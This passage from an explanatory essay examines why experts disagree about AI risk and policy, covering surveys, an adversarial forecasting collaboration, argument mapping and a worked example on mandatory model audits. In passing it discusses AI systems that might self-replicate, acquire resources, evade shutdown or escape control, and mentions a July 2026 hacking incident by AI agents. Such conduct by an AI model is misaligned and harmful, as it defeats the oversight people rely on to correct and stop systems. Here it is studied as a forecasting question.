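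The raw averages for the two groups were close, however, and the large difference appears mainly in comparisons of researchers with the same disciplinary background. The raw averages could hide an effect of researchers' views if, for example, opponents of immigration mostly came from disciplines whose usual methods give higher estimates. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that the result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Once they corrected it, the effect was no longer significant. It was also insignificant in 81 of the 84 models they tried, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which sides with them. Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error and say nothing in the comment warrants a correction.

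A result that depends on how one codes four teams is weak evidence of political bias. Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, the teams' politics, skill, experience and discipline together explain only about 7% of the variation in the estimates in their main regressions. Prior beliefs may therefore affect how readers interpret a team's findings more than they affect the findings themselves.

Readers should still change their beliefs less in response to any one analysis. Suppose the factor of three in Elena and Frank's study came from a 60% chance of a favourable result if audits work and a 20% chance if they don't. If arbitrary choices by analysts change these chances to 50% and 30%, the factor falls to 1.7. Elena would then put the probability that audits work at 29% and Frank would put it at 80%, about as far apart as they began.

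### What AI experts know about AI safety

Estimates of the danger from AI vary even among people who build it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI specialists, mostly academics, about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety research. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Opinions fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others expected agents that develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

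The survey covered instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

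The difference was larger for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. He also ran an experiment that could have helped decide between these explanations. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed respondents' views. But only 87 people completed that part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a few pages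 is also a poor test of how years of reading would affect someone's views.

The table shows average agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
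| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers stand out on the first two statements, but there were at most about ten of them, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The respondents also didn't divide neatly into worried and unworried, since at least a fifth must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated (43% agreed) and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77% agreed).

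### Why AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely meet

Researchers who study harm from AI are divided. AI safety research concentrates on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, while AI ethics research focuses on bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. Both fields draw on several disciplines.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They found that 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. They classed 95.4% of all papers as "disengaged", meaning that the papers don't seriously discuss the other field's positions. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's approach outright, most of them from ethics.

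A language model made these classifications. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with it only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own answers, so the final figure isn't an independent check. Disengagement also doesn't imply hostility, since fairness may not be relevant to a paper on making image recognition more robust.

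Collaboration shows a similar pattern. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also warn that the links between the two camps are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, that share was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the structure of the co-authorship network.

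Individual researchers are also less separated than the 83.1% suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller identify two arguments that divide the camps, and both fit the decision rule. Ethics researchers object that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI already harms. This raises C, the cost of a policy aimed at catastrophe, by adding the present harms that go unaddressed. Safety researchers and engineers object that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. This lowers q, the chance that a policy based on those demands works. The complaint about vagueness is largely testable, but the one about neglected victims also depends on how much weight present harms deserve. Listing each argument's premises would separate the testable claims from the value judgements.

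When AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's field, they agree more than their reputation suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to record the positions of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field. It found support for a given risk or remedy in 71% of cases, conditional support in 26% and rejection in just over 1%. About three-quarters of these papers in each field dealt with how much a safety claim or evaluation can prove. An ethics researcher who doubts that a benchmark measures fairness and a safety researcher who doubts that a test reveals deception both have reason to want better audits. However, authors who choose to discuss the other field may be unusually open to it.

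### Selection into fields

Training in AI safety may make people worry about catastrophe, but people may also enter the field because they are already worried. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 computer science graduates are very worried about AI. If 20% of the worried graduates and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 40 worried members and 16 unworried ones. It will be 71% worried, compared with 17% of the graduates who did something else, a gap of 54 points without anyone changing their mind.

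Selection probably affects other fields too. In a City Journal article about their immigration study, Borjas and Breznau report that half of the participating researchers wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. If such views influence research, most of that influence will be in the same direction, and a consensus among these researchers would be weaker evidence than one would expect from their number.

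Researchers' training may still matter, because disciplines teach different methods and reward different kinds of result. Its effect is hard to separate from that of selection, since researchers' views may have influenced which discipline they chose, and the discipline may then have influenced their views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether the tension between safety and ethics comes more from the disciplines each field draws on than from any conflict of values.

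A better test of whether entering a field changes people's views, or whether fields attract people who already hold them, would record students' views before they specialise and again some years later. Researchers could also study an oversubscribed fellowship that selects qualified applicants by lottery, comparing the later views of those who won places with those who didn't. Nobody appears to have done either for AI safety or AI ethics. Without such studies, surveys can show how views differ between fields but can't establish the cause.

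Safety researchers may differ from other researchers because of their training or because the field attracts people who already hold certain views, and the distinction matters to a government choosing advisers. If training explains the difference, safety researchers may know something that others would accept if they learned it. If selection explains it, their agreement partly reflects what they believed before they studied the subject, and a panel recruited from one field will share that field's starting assumptions.

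### Funding and employers

Money could influence what researchers conclude, which questions they ask and which results they publish. In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firms reported more violations when factories no longer chose or paid them. This is good evidence that money can influence an audit, although the new system also checked the firms' accuracy. Casper and colleagues worry about a similar influence on AI researchers who depend on AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper's observation that experts who stood to gain from government support for AI were especially likely to present AI as inevitable. This correlation doesn't establish that money shaped their views, since people who believe in a technology also tend to seek work on it.

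Surveys of AI experts give less support to the idea that people simply defend their employers. In the 2023 survey of company practices, staff of the leading labs supported constraints on those labs most strongly, though the organisers had chosen them for their knowledge of safety. In Field's survey, industry respondents disagreed more strongly than academics or safety researchers with the claim that safety work wastes time. They were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the gap was 0.3 points, and with groups this small, chance could explain any gap below about 0.6. Neither survey included a question about a law that threatened company profits, so the results don't show how employees would judge one that threatened their own company's.

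The immigration study shows that researchers can disagree even without conflicts of interest. Its organisers removed the usual reward for a striking result, but the teams' findings still ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Eliminating industry money from AI research would therefore not produce agreement, though it might remove a bias that pushes many results in the same direction.

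Like AI companies, non-profits and audit firms can have an interest in the answer. A non-profit that exists to prevent AI catastrophes can raise money more easily if donors think a catastrophe is likely, and a firm that sells audits gains if the law requires them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding and lobbying may be the main causes of open hostility between safety and ethics researchers, but they did not test this.

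A funder with a stake in the result can mislead readers even if every study is honest. Suppose again that a study has a 60% chance of a favourable result if audits work and a 20% chance if they don't. A company that sells audits pays for three independent studies and publishes only a favourable one. The chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, if audits work, and 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, if they don't. The published result is therefore only 1.9 times as likely if audits work as if they don't, whereas it would be three times as likely if the company had run only one study. Elena should raise her probability that audits work from 20% to 32%, rather than to the 43% that a single study would justify. A public register that listed studies before their results were known would let her see that two were missing.

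Tracking people who move between universities, companies and non-profits could show whether employers change researchers' views. If their views shift after the move, the new employer may have influenced them. If they already shared their new colleagues' views before moving, selection is the more likely explanation.

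## Separating disagreement over evidence from disagreement over assumptions

Elena and Frank could see why they disagreed about audits because each had stated a starting probability, a reading of the study and a threshold for acting. Experts in real debates rarely state all three. The variance decomposition of economists' growth forecasts recovered some of this information, but it relied on numbers, and most arguments about AI policy contain few. Researchers have therefore tried having opponents work together for weeks, and sorting the premises of arguments that people have already made in public. An older method tests the experts themselves instead of examining their arguments.

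### Eight weeks of organised argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

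The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The exercise therefore compared two groups the organisers had chosen for their disagreement rather than two disciplines.

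The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, where each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected.

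Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, although some participants still felt their opponents had misunderstood them.

### How much one answer could change

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the risk if it didn't.

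The researchers then scored each crux in two ways. The first score, the value of information, measures how much the answer would reduce one person's uncertainty on average. For a probability p, uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if they don't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. Using logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 once she knew the answer. The crux would remove only 2% of her uncertainty, but it would still rank among the concerned group's better ones.

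The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much learning the answer would narrow or widen the gap between two people. One of the highest-scoring cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap by 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 bears on this crux but doesn't settle it, because a successful attack doesn't show that a model can do all three things.

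The table shows the median answers to four of the questions. Before considering any of them, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find models that can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
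| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |

Part of the disagreement is about whom to trust, since each group would change its mind most if people like its own members changed theirs. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change if alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved theirs.

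The low scores also partly follow from the sceptics' low starting estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, so no crux can be expected to move her far. Even if a crux is resolved in 2030, the two groups still expect different things over the following 70 years. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

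Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group gave more weight. An epidemiologist and a theoretical economist might disagree about AI policy for a similar reason, having learned to trust different kinds of evidence.

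The last row of the table is closest to a policy of mandatory audits. The groups disagreed widely about whether the United States would require testing, but the median member of each would give the same estimate of catastrophe either way. They may still have thought testing was useful, because participants seem to have considered everything they could infer from such a law being passed. The law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become more alarming, and the two effects could cancel out. On a separate question about AI regulation, the concerned group's median estimate was 18% if the regulation was adopted and 28% if it wasn't.

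### Sorting the premises of an argument

An adversarial collaboration needs willing opponents and a lot of their time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, worked instead from recordings of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often deal with AI. From almost 500 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026, they extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each.

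They sorted the premises into five types:

- current facts, such as "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs"
- forecasts, such as "AI systems will keep improving"
- causal claims, such as "gradual development leaves time to add safeguards"
- definitions, such as what counts as a relationship
- values, such as "human company is preferable to a chatbot's"

Language models did nearly all of this work. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, analysed each text separately, and a third, from OpenAI, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for conflicting premises. They marked a conflict as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had resolved the others.

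One pair is the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Neither disputes that extinction would be terrible, but LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven conflicts between them but traced these to only three underlying questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

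Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot companion company, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the reductions she reports, but he thinks real human interaction is better, so a larger trial of the chatbot would not address his objection.

The next table gives the average share of root conflicts of each type in three debates. The last row combines two types, and its share is what remains after subtracting the other three rows.

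| Type of root conflict | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values and definitions | 15.2% | 6.9% | 40.1% |

Speakers in the debates on existential risk and jobs disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what. They stated many current facts but seldom disagreed about them. In the existential risk debate, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19% of the root conflicts. Values and definitions were much more prominent in the companionship debate, although causal claims were still the most common type.

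The result for companionship is less certain than it appears in the table. People who talk about companionship state more value premises, so we would expect some extra conflict over values. Conflicts over values exceeded the expected level by 7.8 percentage points and conflicts over definitions by 3.7, but neither excess was statistically significant. The debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and just 26% of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% in the debate about existential risk.

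The coding also needs more checking. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but nobody independently checked how the models identified and classified the conflicts. The first two models both found a given conflict only about 70% of the time. They also had to infer the 42.5% of value premises that speakers left unstated. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of any field, and Koçak and colleagues didn't compare disciplines.

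When two speakers disagreed about whether something was valid evidence, Koçak and colleagues coded the disagreement as a conflict over values. This rule matters especially for comparing disciplines. It would apply, for example, to an economist who dismisses a laboratory test of an AI model because it doesn't show how companies behave. But that dispute is partly factual, because people can check whether similar tests have predicted behaviour in the past. The researchers acknowledge that their five types don't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as evidence.

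They also argue that the Forecasting Research Institute's project supports their finding that disagreements about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts. That support is weak, because the institute's participants were estimating a probability, which gave them little occasion to express their values. People draw on their values when they decide what to do about the probability. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone with this view could disagree widely with others about the forecast and still agree with them about the policy.

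Even when a dispute is about causes, it may not be possible to settle it soon. Economists can observe whether new jobs replace old ones, but nobody can test in advance whether a superintelligent system would escape control. This is partly why the collaboration's best cruxes closed so little of the gap.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

If experts can't agree, a government might give more weight to those with better judgement. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out the best-known method for this in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Volcanologists have used it to assess the danger from a volcano on Montserrat, and climate researchers have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets could raise sea levels.

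Experts first answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each quantity they give a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and the middle 45% of the time, between the middle and the high 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. The method compares these shares, p, with the shares, s, in which the true values actually fell:

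2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of test questions and Σ means adding up the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance.

Suppose Grace and Henry each answer ten questions. For Grace, one true value falls below her low figure, one falls above her high figure and four fall in each of the two middle ranges. Her result is 0.9, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. Henry sets his low and high figures too close together, so three true values fall below his low figure, three fall above his high figure and only two fall in each middle range. His result is 15, which gives a score of about 0.002.

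The method multiplies each expert's calibration score by a measure of how informative their ranges are, because an expert could be right every time by giving very wide ranges. Even if Henry's ranges were twice as informative as Grace's, his weight would be about 0.4% of hers. In practice, the organisers would probably exclude him.

Suitable test questions are hard to find for rare harms. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so experts would have to answer questions about something else. Small probabilities are also slow to test. If someone rates events at 0.1%, a researcher would need about 300 separate forecasts, none of which came true, to rule out a real chance of 1%.

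In the 2022 tournament that preceded the adversarial collaboration, how superforecasters compared with domain experts depended on which questions were used to test them. The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its short-term questions had been resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. For a set of mathematics problems, the experts had assigned 21.4% and the superforecasters 9.3%. For the other two benchmarks, the experts had assigned 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters 7.2% and 20.1%.

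In the same tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Equal weights, which the overall results would support, give a combined estimate of 1.7%. Weights based only on the three benchmarks would favour the experts by about 17 to 1 (21.4/9.3 × 25/7.2 × 43.5/20.1) if the three results counted as independent tests, and would raise the combined estimate to 2.9%. We can't tell from the scores whether predicting a model's result on a mathematics test is good evidence of skill at predicting extinction, so someone has to make that judgement to choose the weights.

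Audits are easier to assess in this way than extinction, because researchers have already measured what happened under similar laws. Experts who hadn't seen the results could estimate how many New York employers published a hiring audit, or what share of excessive pollution readings Gujarat's auditors reported. An expert on enforcement might do well on the first question but badly on a test of how auditors find flaws in software, so the organisers would need to weight each expert's answers separately for each part of the problem.

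A panel can also report disagreement without combining the answers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* recommends learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability, and may set out alternative interpretations. A government can then see where experts differ, but must still decide whom to believe.

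### Breaking down a disagreement about mandatory audits

Suppose that Irene and Jonas are assessing a law that requires all frontier developers to have their models audited. All of the numbers in this example are illustrative. The share of risk that the law removes is

r = compliance × detection × correction

This adapts the earlier formula for r by replacing the share of risk that comes from covered developers with compliance, the share of developers that commission a proper audit. Detection and correction mean the same as before. The formula assumes that the three factors are independent, which means, for example, that developers who comply are no safer than those who don't.

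| Factor | Irene | Jonas | Irene's figure ÷ Jonas's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Correction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 32% |
| Share of risk removed | 0.43 | 0.10 | 4.3 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply. Compliance accounts for ln 1.8 ÷ ln 4.32, or 40%, of the gap between the two estimates, regardless of the order in which the factors are changed. With subtraction, its share would depend on the order. If Jonas adopted Irene's figure for compliance first, his estimate would rise by 8 percentage points, from 10% to 18%. If he adopted it last, the same change would add 19 points, from 24% to 43%.

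Political scientists and legal scholars could do the most to pin down the compliance figure. They could compare earlier audit laws with different penalties and inspection powers, then count how many developers comply with the new law. New York's hiring law shows that such a count requires a reliable list of who is covered. The 2024 survey of experts left compliance out, because respondents were told to assume that the law worked as intended. If Irene and Jonas both set compliance at 1, their estimates would be 48% and 20%, and the gap on the logarithmic scale would shrink by 40% even though neither had any new evidence.

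Detection is mainly a question for computer scientists. They could give auditors a mix of safe models and models with planted flaws, then count how many of the flawed ones the auditors identified at each level of access. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result would probably be an upper limit on the real detection rate. Economists could also contribute, since detection depends partly on auditors' incentives, as in Gujarat.

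Economists could track whether developers fix each problem in an audit report, and compare places or periods with different penalties. Computer scientists would have to retest the models, because a developer might fix only the examples in the report.

The factor that contributes most to the gap isn't always the best one to study first. With the earlier figures of a $200 million expected annual loss and a $30 million audit cost, the law is worth having if it removes more than 15% of the risk. Irene supports the law and Jonas opposes it. Compliance and correction are cruxes for Jonas, meaning that he would change his mind if he accepted Irene's figure for either one. His estimate of the risk removed would rise to 18% with her compliance figure and 16% with her correction figure, but only to the 15% threshold with her detection figure. None of the three is a crux for Irene, because even with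 Jonas's compliance figure she would expect the law to remove 24% of the risk.

Suppose research settles all three factors, at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The law then removes 21% of the risk and prevents $42 million of expected damage a year, so by the earlier figures it is worth having. Jonas could still oppose it if he thought the yearly chance of a major incident was 1% instead of 2%, because the benefit would fall to $21 million. He could also argue that many developers would have hired auditors anyway. Both disagreements are about facts, though they are hard to settle. If Jonas kept his 1% but gave the harm from an incident twice the weight, the benefit would return to $42 million and he would support the law. Research on audits can't settle how much weight he should give that harm.

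### Values in the choice of what to measure

Irene and Jonas may not disagree about compliance. Suppose nine of ten developers obey the law, and the tenth is responsible for half of the risk. Irene's 0.9 could be the share of developers that obey, and Jonas's 0.5 the share of risk that comes from those developers. Both figures would then be correct, and more data on compliance would not make them match. The formula requires Jonas's figure, but a regulator who cared mainly about treating companies equally might have good reason to publish Irene's.

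Measuring detection raises a similar problem, because someone must decide which models count as dangerous. An auditor might find nearly every model that can help someone make a pathogen but few that discriminate against job applicants. Counting the second group as dangerous would lower the measured detection rate, even though the auditor's work was the same. Whether to count it depends partly on which harms people think the law should prevent.

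In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, how much the two groups, 22 people in all, disagreed depended heavily on the outcome and period they were asked about. Their initial medians for an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%, which differ by a factor of 250. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. For a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI halving the population or making human life miserable, they were 40% and 30%. A researcher who asks only about existential catastrophe by 2100 will report a deep division, but evidence alone can't show that this is the outcome that matters most.
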